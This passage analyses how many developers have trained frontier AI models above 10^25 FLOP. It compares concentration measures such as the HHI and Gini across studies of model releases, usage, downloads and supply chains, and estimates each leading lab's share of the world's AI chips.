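Suppose m is 24.5 and k is 2 for some benchmark. The estimated training compute is then about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that scores 80%, 4 × 10^25 for one that scores 90%, and 9.4 × 10^25 for one that scores 95%. Near the top of the curve, five more percentage points can more than double the estimate, so a single benchmark is unreliable. Epoch AI takes the median across all the benchmarks it has for a model.

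Because training methods improve, a 2025 model can beat a 2023 model trained with the same compute, and a curve based on older models would overestimate the newer model's compute. Epoch AI therefore fits its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others, or for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute alone would suggest. Epoch AI used its judgement to include these models, because they performed at least as well as models already on the list and their developers had plenty of chips.

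Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared each one by eye with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Viewers preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen, and both companies had the resources for larger training runs, so Epoch AI added both models to the list. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models of this size.

### How accurate the list is

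Epoch AI tested the benchmark method on models whose training compute it already knew. It removed one model or model family at a time from the data, refitted the curves, and compared the resulting estimate with the true figure. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0.

An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch AI removed the Llama 3 family, the method put a model that had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at 2.0 × 10^25. The published results cover five models below the threshold, and the method would have placed these two above it. The one larger model in the test stayed above the threshold both times. This very small sample suggests that benchmark scores are more likely to wrongly count a model as above the threshold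 than to miss one.

This affects the count of models much more than the count of developers. Epoch AI has some evidence besides benchmark scores, such as training costs, hardware or the amount of training data, for at least one model from each of the twelve developers. It labels ten of the 33 models speculative, all of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Removing those ten would leave 23 models but still twelve developers.

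The developers near the threshold have less certain places on the list. If every estimate were too high by a factor of 2.2, Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco and Inflection would drop out and seven developers would remain. This is a harsh test, because most of the estimates for these five come from direct calculation, which is more precise. Inflection reported its own figure, but it is exactly 10^25. Epoch AI includes models with "at least" that much compute, while the EU's threshold is "greater than" that much, so Inflection's place could depend on rounding.

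The true number could also be higher. Epoch AI named 22 more models that it thinks used less than 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out. For some, the range of plausible estimates includes the threshold. Others had too little information for an estimate, but they ranked well and their developers had the resources to train at that scale. Including all 22 would bring the list to 55 models. The number of developers would grow by less, because some of these models come from companies already counted. Of the two video models among the 22, Kling would add its developer, the Chinese company Kuaishou, but Seedance comes from ByteDance, which is already counted.

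### Missing models and double counting

Epoch AI can count only publicly known models. Companies usually announce a model some time after training it, so any list is a little out of date when it appears. Unreleased models from leading developers don't affect the count of organisations at 10^25, which already includes those developers, but these models could change the count at 10^26. A military laboratory or secretive start-up that had never announced a model would be missing altogether. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has looked into ways of checking for such cases, and its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU* discusses the difficulty of verifying undeclared training runs. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become public, which seems reasonable for companies that need revenue from customers to pay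 for their chips.

Developers keep training compute secret much more often than they keep models secret. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues counted 81 confirmed models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that may have passed that level. By October, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 confirmed models and 94 probable ones. Counting only confirmed models would have left out about half of the candidates in April and more than 40% in October. The problem is worst for the largest models. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose model size, the amount of training data or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models.

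Counts based on notable models also leave out many large models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. Fewer models are left out closer to the frontier, where a new model almost always gets attention.

Joint projects can inflate a count of organisations. If a company and two universities publish a model together, a database may credit all three. Four of the 20 organisations on Stanford's chart are universities or university institutes, with nine credits between them. Only one of the 95 notable models came from academia alone and five came from collaborations between industry and academia, so several of those nine credits must refer to the same models. Tsinghua University in Beijing has four of the credits, but they don't show that it could train a frontier model without an industrial partner.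 Leaving out the four academic institutions would reduce the named organisations to 16.

Fine-tuned versions cause a similar problem for counts of models. Epoch AI tries to count each large training run once. For example, it treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The many variants of Llama 3.1-405B also count as one model in the list of 33, but the list does not seem consistent. It has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3, although Epoch AI believes that o1 and o3 were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, three entries describe one large training run, though the number of developers stays the same.

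Fine-tuning increases the number of developers only when another firm does it and the count credits that firm with the original model's compute. If twenty other firms fine-tuned one developer's model, the count would rise from one to 21. Under preliminary guidelines that the EU's AI Office proposed in April 2025, a firm that modifies a model above the threshold would become the provider of a new one only if the modification itself used more than a third of the threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, no publicly available model met that condition at the time, so this rule would have added no developers to the count.

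Developers can also stay on a list long after they have stopped competing. Inflection announced its first model above 10^25 FLOP in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the company's three co-founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses, but it is still one of the twelve. A list of everyone who has ever passed a fixed threshold can only get longer, so it is a poor measure of whether the field is narrowing. The table can also count models too early. Meta's place near the top depends on Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training when Epoch AI added it.

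### What has changed since mid-2025

The count of one or two developers above 10^26 FLOP is almost certainly out of date. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind and OpenAI each use around 16 times that much computing power. In 2025 it projected about 30 models of this size by the start of 2027.

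A developer that has the chips has not necessarily used them for one enormous training run, since most research computing goes into experiments. The largest run also does not always produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. At about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 is still the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, even though xAI's rivals have since released several generations of models. This is more likely because the rivals have not disclosed their compute than because they have not done large runs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have very likely all passed 10^26 FLOP by now.

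There is less evidence about how many developers have passed 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, attributes the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". It also links to an October report on China's six leading AI firms. Adding the five developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks, all American-owned, gives a total of eleven. This is only a rough estimate of the current number, because some of the Chinese firms may not have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP and the total leaves out Mistral and Nvidia.

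## How is a list of developers turned into a concentration figure?

A list of developers, such as the twelve above 10^25 FLOP, counts each one equally. To measure how concentrated the group is, an analyst also needs each developer's share of something, such as models released in a year or user requests, and a formula that combines those shares into one number. On a scale where a monopoly scores 10,000, recent figures for AI models range from about 360 to more than 5,500. The studies all use the same formula, so their results differ because the shares they put into it differ.

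### Four measures of the same shares

The concentration ratio adds up the shares of the largest few developers. For the top four,

CR₄ = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

where s₁ is the largest share, s₂ the next largest, and so on. The ratio needs data only on the leaders, but it ignores how they divide the market among themselves. Four developers with 22.5% each have a ratio of 90%, and so do one developer with 81% and three with 3% each.

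The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares every share before adding:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of the developers' percentage shares. Squaring gives large developers extra weight, so one developer with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four with 10% each add only 400 in total. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the same sum with shares written as fractions of 1. If the shares measure usage, this result is the probability that two randomly chosen requests went to the same developer.

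The effective number of developers is 10,000 divided by the HHI. It is the number of equal-sized developers that would produce the same HHI, and is easier to picture than the HHI itself. For example, an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four equal-sized developers.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. For n developers, it takes the difference in share between every pair, adds these differences up and divides by n:

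G = (1/n) × Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|, counting each pair once

It is 0 when all developers are equal and approaches 1 when one of many holds everything.

Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, and the effective number is 3.3. The differences in share between the six pairs of developers add up to 100 percentage points, or 1, and dividing by the four developers gives a Gini of 0.25. Now suppose 100 hobbyists enter and take 0.01% each, while the original four keep the other 99% in the same proportions.

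| Measure | Four developers | The same four plus 100 hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Top-four ratio | 100% | 99% |
| HHI | 3,000 | 2,940 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Customers would barely notice the newcomers and the HHI would hardly move, but the Gini would go from fairly equal to almost completely unequal. The Gini can also miss large differences in concentration, since it is 0 both for two developers with half the market each and for 200 developers with half a percent each. It is useful for measuring how unequal a known group is, but poor for judging whether a few developers dominate, because the result depends on how many tiny ones the researcher finds.

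### What the 1,800 mark is for

Studies of AI often compare their HHI results with 1,800, a threshold from American merger policy. In *Guideline 1*, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a company with over 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption with other evidence.

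When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab. If the developers with 20% and 10% in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, to 3,400, and the agencies would presume harm.

The agencies introduced this threshold in 1982. In 2010 they raised it to an HHI above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and in 2023 they returned it to 1,800 and 100. The Trump administration kept the 2023 version. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025), from the law firm Covington, cautions that it was too early to tell how much the new guidelines would change courts' analysis.

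The 1,800 threshold, equivalent to between five and six equal companies, is a screening tool for mergers, not a general test of whether an industry has a problem. The agencies apply it only after defining a "relevant market", roughly a set of products that customers would accept as substitutes for one another. None of the AI studies below defines such a market. Where shares are hard to measure, the agencies can count significant competitors instead under the guideline. That may suit frontier AI well, since nobody outside the companies has complete sales or usage data.

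### Recent figures

The widest spread comes from a single paper. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (Akimitsu, 2026) calculates the index for models in three ways. The index is about 490 when based on each developer's share of the 164 models that Epoch AI's database lists for 2025. It is 1,149 when based on shares of usage on the routing service OpenRouter on 20 July 2026, and 5,539 when models released in the first seven months of 2026 are grouped by the developer's country.

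In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looks at inference services, meaning the sale of access to models that run on the seller's computers. The index for that market fell 54%, from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to 2,086 at the start of 2026.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studies the market for open models, using data on 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It plots the HHI over time and lists the shares of the ten developers with the most downloads among models less than a year old. Those shares imply an HHI of roughly 460 to 570 for the year to August 2025.

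Cen and colleagues compute the index from the links in their map of the AI supply chain. The index is about 360 for links that involve AI models.

| Source | What the shares divide up | Period | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Reported links involving models, by organisation | November 2022 to October 2026 | 360 | 28 |
| Longpre and colleagues | Downloads of recent open models, by developer | Year to August 2025 | 460 to 570 (from top ten) | 18 to 22 |
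| Akimitsu | Models released, by developer | 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Akimitsu | Usage on OpenRouter, by developer | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Du | Inference services, by company | Early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu | Models released, by country | January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |

Only the last two rows are above 1,800, and the merger guidelines don't apply to the last one because it measures the shares of countries, not companies. A merger that leaves the index below 1,800 can still trigger the guidelines' separate 30% test for market share. For example, the largest developer on OpenRouter had 19% of usage. If it merged with a rival that had 15%, the index would rise by 570 points to only 1,719, but the new company would have a 34% share.

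### Releases, usage and money

Counting releases gives a small research model as much weight as the best model of the year. A developer can raise its share by releasing one product in three sizes, while a developer that puts all its resources into a single excellent model gets only a small share. Equal weighting lowers the concentration index, because many organisations can release a model but few can train a leading one.

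Selecting models more strictly raises the concentration figure. Akimitsu describes all 164 models from 2025 as frontier models, a broad definition that implies about three a week. In Stanford's count of notable models for the same year, the top three developers alone contribute about 690 points, more than Akimitsu's total. The list of 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which covers 2023 to mid-2025, includes twelve developers and gives an index of 1,368, or an effective number of 7.3. That is nearly three times Akimitsu's figure, although the periods differ.

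Usage is closer to what most people mean by market share. OpenRouter measures it in tokens, and a token from a cheap model counts as much as one from an expensive model, even though Du found that input prices on OpenRouter ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens.

If four developers have equal token usage, the HHI by tokens is 2,500. But if one charges $10 per million tokens and the other three charge $0.50, the expensive developer has 87% of the revenue, and the HHI by revenue is about 7,600. Both figures are valid, but the token index is better for judging whose models people rely on, and the revenue index is better for judging who can pay for the next training run.

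Du's shares are the least certain of the usage figures. Du had no company sales data and estimated market shares from proxies, so the four-digit results look more exact than they are. They still show that the index fell because OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. That drop cut OpenAI's squared share from 4,225 points to 1,156, a loss of 3,069 points, while the whole index fell by only 2,472. The combined contribution of all the other companies therefore rose, from about 330 points to 930. The market went from one dominant company to several large ones, including DeepSeek, which grew from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The top-four ratio changed far less, from about 95% to 81%, because it stays the same when business moves from the largest company to the next three.

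The index's fall has also slowed, from 1,343 points in the first year to 204 in the last. Du nevertheless concludes that the market is correcting itself, which makes antitrust action less urgent, and calls an index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated". That label comes from the 2010 merger guidelines, which put the moderate band between 1,500 and 2,500, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Those guidelines had been superseded by the time Du wrote, and under the new ones the market was still highly concentrated.

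### Where the market begins and ends

A developer's share depends on the total it is measured against, so the choice of total can change the concentration figure even when the data stay the same. Suppose people use AI for five tasks in equal amounts, and five developers each specialise in a different one, with 80% of the use in that task and 5% in each of the others. Each developer then has 20% of overall use, and the HHI is 2,000. Within each task, however, the HHI is 6,500. A translator who needs a translation model faces the more concentrated market for that task.

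*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own language models, splits OpenRouter's 2025 usage by type of application. It finds that concentration varies, with a small number of commercial providers dominating translation, programming, and legal and health tasks. The guide concludes that governments are unlikely to compete effectively where the market is already highly concentrated.

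It also calculates the index for individual models as well as developers. The index for models can only be the same or lower. A developer with 40% of usage contributes 1,600 points, but if that usage is split equally between two models, each contributes 400. The index for models reflects dependence on particular models and should not stand in for a count of developers.

Grouping developers by country raises the index. On one day in July 2026, Chinese developers accounted for about 66% of usage on OpenRouter and American developers for 33%, so the index was roughly 5,450 by country, compared with 1,149 by developer.

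Akimitsu's country index for releases is above 5,000 for 2026, but Akimitsu marks that figure as provisional. It is based on only 23 models, so reassigning a few would change it noticeably. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives 5,539, and moving two models from the first country to the second lowers it to 4,934. In 2025, Chinese developers released 79 of 164 models and American developers released 68, which implies an index of just over 4,000. The rise from 2,977 in 2023 to about 4,000 in 2025 is better evidence of a trend than the jump in 2026, which is a partial year. It does seem safe to say that two countries produce the great majority of these models.

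A further problem with a national index for open models is that most downloads in the year to August 2025 went to developers that Longpre and colleagues could not place in any country. Models from unaffiliated users accounted for 34% of downloads and those from international online groups for 24%, compared with 17% for China and 16% for the United States.

### The unlisted remainder

Most sources name the leaders and group everyone else as "others." Suppose "others" hold 20% of a market. They add 400 points to the HHI if they are one company, 20 points if they are twenty companies with 1% each, and almost nothing if they are thousands of hobbyists.

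Akimitsu includes the remainder in the market total but does not square it, which treats it as an endless number of tiny developers. Akimitsu notes that this gives a lower bound. An upper bound can often be calculated too. The ten leading developers in the Hugging Face data had 53.4% of downloads, and their squared shares add up to 463 points. The tenth had 2.2%, so no developer outside the list can have had more. The remaining 46.6% can therefore add at most 46.6 × 2.2, or about 103 points, which puts the index between 463 and 566. The remainder matters little here because the list is long and ends with a small developer. A source that named only the top two developers and left a third of unknown size in the remainder would be much less informative.

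### Who gets the credit for a download

On Hugging Face's list for that year, lmstudio-community was the largest developer, with 16.4% of downloads. It converts other developers' models into formats that run efficiently on ordinary computers and does not train large models from scratch. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it had about 24% of recent downloads, while DeepSeek had 9.6% and Alibaba's Qwen team had 4.6%.

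For some charts, Longpre and colleagues therefore use a second method, which credits the developer of the original model. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains the method. The researchers trace each downloaded model back to its parent, the model it was recorded as being made from, and repeat this until they reach a model with no known parent. If a model has several parents, they follow only the first one listed. If the maker of a derived model did not document its parent, that maker gets the credit, so poor record-keeping makes the market look more dispersed.

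Whether downloads are credited to the group that converted a model or to its original developer could make a large difference. If every download from the three converting groups were of a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's share would be 34%, and the lower bound for the index would rise from 463 to about 1,220. The true effect is certainly smaller, since the groups convert models from many developers. Crediting the original developer is the better method for measuring who trains the models that people use.

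Some testing software also inflates download counts by automatically fetching old models over and over without anyone using them. The researchers count at most one download per user, per model, per day, and their main results include only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. In the later version, they repeated the analysis with a six-month age limit and with no limit, and the broad pattern remained.

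Concentration in open-model downloads fell and then partly recovered. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion appeared, thousands of people published their own variants of it, and the share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration started to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained users.

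The paper puts the 2021 index at around 0.3 for nations and 0.6 for developers, on a scale from 0 to 1, but these two values are probably swapped. An HHI cannot exceed the share of the largest participant, so an index of 0.6 would require one developer to have a share of at least 60%, and the top three together had no more than that. An index of 0.3 for developers, or 3,000 on the usual scale, fits the shares much better.

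These data don't cover the most capable closed models. OpenAI appears in them mainly because of its older open models for images and speech, and Anthropic's Claude can't appear. The later version of the paper warns against reading download shares as measures of revenue, deployment or economic power.

### When links stand in for sales

Cen and colleagues count reported links between two companies, such as licences or partnerships, and define an organisation's share as its fraction of these links. This differs from a market share because a licence that supplies millions of users counts as much as a small pilot project. They expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

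Their results for links involving models are a real case where the Gini suggests high concentration and the HHI suggests low concentration. The Gini is 0.873, close to its maximum, while the HHI is about 360, which would count as very low in any merger review. Most of the 1,204 companies in this part of the network have only a few links, and many are customers, so they affect the figures in the same way as the 100 hobbyists in the example above. Cen and colleagues also report that the top 10% of companies have 85% of the links, but that group contains about 120 companies.

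The low HHI is misleading too. Every link has two ends, so even a company that took part in every link would hold only half of the ends. If one developer supplied all the other 1,203 companies and there were no other links, it would be a monopoly in the ordinary sense, but the index would be only about 2,500. The 1,800 threshold is therefore not meaningful on this scale.

Cen and colleagues prefer to compare the effective number, 27.6, with the 36 providers they started from, and take the lower figure as a sign that the supply of models is fairly concentrated. This is weak evidence, because the network behind the 27.6 includes customers and investors as well as developers. Comparing parts of the network, all built from the same search, is more informative. Computing hardware has an index of 540, higher than models (360), data (260) or investment (120).

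They also conclude that concentration rose between late 2022 and mid-2026, reporting that the Gini, the top 10%'s share and the effective number all trended upwards. But a rising effective number means a falling HHI, so the third measure shows less concentration. The growing number of companies could explain all three trends. Newcomers with one or two links push up the Gini, and the top 10% contains more companies as the network grows.

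### Are models the least concentrated layer?

Akimitsu argues mainly that public debate has focused on the wrong part of the industry. The paper calculates the HHI for each layer of the supply chain, from models through cloud computing and chips to minerals, and finds that it rises sharply towards the raw inputs.

| Layer | HHI | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage (OpenRouter) | 1,149 | 19% |
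| Cloud infrastructure | 1,410 | 63% for the top three |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 74% for the top three |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | About 57% |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 90% (TSMC) |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 10,000 | 100% (ASML) |
| Gallium production | 9,804 | 99% (China) |

The upper end of this ranking is reliable, because no reasonable way of counting would put today's model developers there. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, so its index can't be lower than 3,333. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

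The lower end is much less certain, because the gap between models and cloud is only about 260 points and both of Akimitsu's figures for models by developer probably understate concentration at the frontier. The release count does not account for capability, and the list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 1,368, almost the same as cloud.

The usage figure leaves out everyone who goes directly to a developer or a cloud company instead of through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its selection of models and its user base are limited, and its numbers are skewed towards models that have no interface of their own. If, for illustration, 90% of all use bypassed OpenRouter and one developer had half of that, that developer would have at least 45% of the whole market and contribute at least 2,025 points by itself. Du's estimate of 2,086 has weaknesses, but it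 is higher than the figures for both cloud and chip design software.

Akimitsu's comparison also mixes units, measuring models and chips by company but minerals by country. Measured by country, models score 5,539, which makes them about as concentrated as cobalt mining (5,562) and rare earth mining (5,054). Copper mining scores 1,206, close to the figure for model usage, even though it is at the far end of the supply chain.

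Defining the cloud market broadly lowers its concentration figure. Because cloud is near the users' end of the supply chain, this makes the rise in concentration towards chips and minerals look steeper. Akimitsu argues the opposite, that choosing the broader market definition where there was a choice, as with cloud, makes the gradient look flatter than it is.

Models are therefore less concentrated than the chipmaking steps with the fewest suppliers, which matters to anyone worried about supply. It is unproven that they are also less concentrated than cloud computing, and better data on direct usage, or on who holds the computing power needed to train at the frontier, could easily reverse that order.

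### Why concentration is not market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers. Economists once inferred it fairly directly from concentration, but many now warn against doing so. Akimitsu reviews several of these warnings. Berry, Gaynor and Scott Morton argued in 2019 that economists need to study market power industry by industry. Shapiro pointed out the same year that concentration can rise because an efficient company wins customers, which is what competition should reward. Even a company with a high market share may be unable to raise prices if newcomers can enter easily or its customers are powerful.

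Market boundaries add to the difficulty because they can change the result. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter found that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang found that the median concentration index in narrowly defined product markets fell between 1994 and 2019, despite the widespread belief that American industry had become more concentrated.

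The warning also applies to low figures. Akimitsu calls the model layer competitive because usage is spread across many developers, but a developer with 19% of usage could have considerable power over customers who need something that only its model can do. In a market of twenty developers, a customer has only three options if only three of the developers' models are good enough for the job.

Prices give more direct evidence. In Du's data, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 in late 2024. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a rival, R1, for $0.55, which was 96% less. Du's concentration index fell only from 2,650 to 2,290 between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

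Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell such a model for 55 cents if the work were inherently expensive. This is plausible, but DeepSeek may have had lower costs, as Du credits its design with an 18-fold cut in computation per token. It may also have sold at a loss to win customers. In the following quarter, OpenAI was selling its next reasoning model, o3, for $10, about 18 times R1's price. If customers paid that because o3 could do things R1 could not, OpenAI's pricing power came from its lead in capability, which market-share indexes don't measure.

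## How much of the world's AI computing power do frontier developers use?

At the end of 2025, five frontier developers used roughly 40% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for nearly half of that, and they rented almost all of their chips from other companies.

### Why count chips?

A developer needs a huge stock of chips to train a frontier model, so the size of a developer's stock is an early sign of whether it could train one. Sales and download figures are available only after release, and they omit models that a company keeps for internal use. Laws usually refer to the compute used for a single training run, but the whole stock determines how many such runs a developer can attempt. Epoch AI notes that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

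More computing power does not guarantee a better model. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding with AI agents, although it probably had more computing power than Anthropic a few months earlier.

The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up the computing power of different makes of chip. To convert a chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides the chip's top speed in low-precision 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

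Top speed is a poorer guide to how many customers a chip can serve, because that also depends on the chip's memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for these factors. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Much of the difference comes from Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100's. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Blackwell chips provided 73% of this serving capacity but 50% of total top speed.

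Blackwell chips made up most of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025, while about half of Anthropic's power supply went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate OpenAI's lead in serving capacity. But the new index also has errors. In a test with one model, a Blackwell chip handled only about half the work the index predicted.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them, not the laboratory that uses them. By its count, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

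These shares add at least 1,150 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI, the sum of squared shares) for chip ownership. Google's 25% adds 625 points. The other four companies together own 46%, which adds 529 points if they split it equally and more if they don't.

OpenAI and Anthropic would have very small shares in an index of who owns AI chips. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Anthropic has relied mostly on Amazon and Google. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, partly because both run recommender systems, the models that choose which adverts and posts people see. Recommender systems can be as large as some language models and bring in a lot of money, so a frontier laboratory has to compete with them for its own company's chips.

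Ownership figures show who could raise a developer's rent or refuse to supply it, but we need usage figures to see who can train and run models now. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a rival laboratory, about $3.1 billion a month for chips into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Anthropic has also started buying its own chips and installing them in rented data centres, so it will appear in future ownership figures too.

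### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their computing power from electricity, spending and data-centre records. It gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly picks a random value from each range and calculates the developer's computing power. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the interval.

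OpenAI is the easiest case because it has published the power capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. How much computing power that capacity supports depends on the chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents. OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all 1.9 GW went to H100s, or 2.3 million if it all went to GB200s.

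Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. The simulation includes a 10% chance that the published power figures cover whole buildings, including cooling, which would leave less power for the chips. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the total from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 and got 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 and the estimate from power is 384,000.

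Epoch AI bases its estimate for Anthropic on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power. Because OpenAI is a competitor and may be biased, the simulation uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide roughly a quarter less computing power per watt than Anthropic's other chips. The resulting estimate is 1.19 million.

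Spending figures suggest a lower total. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. The gap may exist because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which lends some support to the higher estimate.

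The best evidence of SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) computing power comes from its data centres. Company statements and satellite images suggest that its two Colossus sites near Memphis had about 554,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for other sites and rented chips. The main uncertainty is whether part of an expansion at the second site was running by the end of the year.

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, are much harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that 69% of Google's chips were working and that half of those served its cloud business. It guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half, because businesses use Gemini through Google's cloud, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the working chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assigns about half of Meta's working chips to the AI division and calls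 the range around that share "vibe-sy".

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | End of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
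| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The 2025 figures are from the September 2026 launch of Epoch AI's explorer. The explorer's documentation lists a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The intervals for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by then.

### The same figures with two denominators

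Converting these estimates to shares also requires a total. In May, Epoch AI estimated that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million were working, and five developers used well under half of them. The table below uses Epoch AI's rougher May figures to calculate the HHI in two ways.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of the five | HHI points | Share of the world's 16 million | HHI points |
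|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9 | 30.4% | 924 | 11.9% | 141 |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 27.2% | 740 | 10.6% | 113 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 16.0% | 256 | 6.3% | 39 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 16.0% | 256 | 6.3% | 39 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 10.4% | 108 | 4.1% | 17 |
| Total | 6.25 | 100% | about 2,280 | 39% | about 350 |

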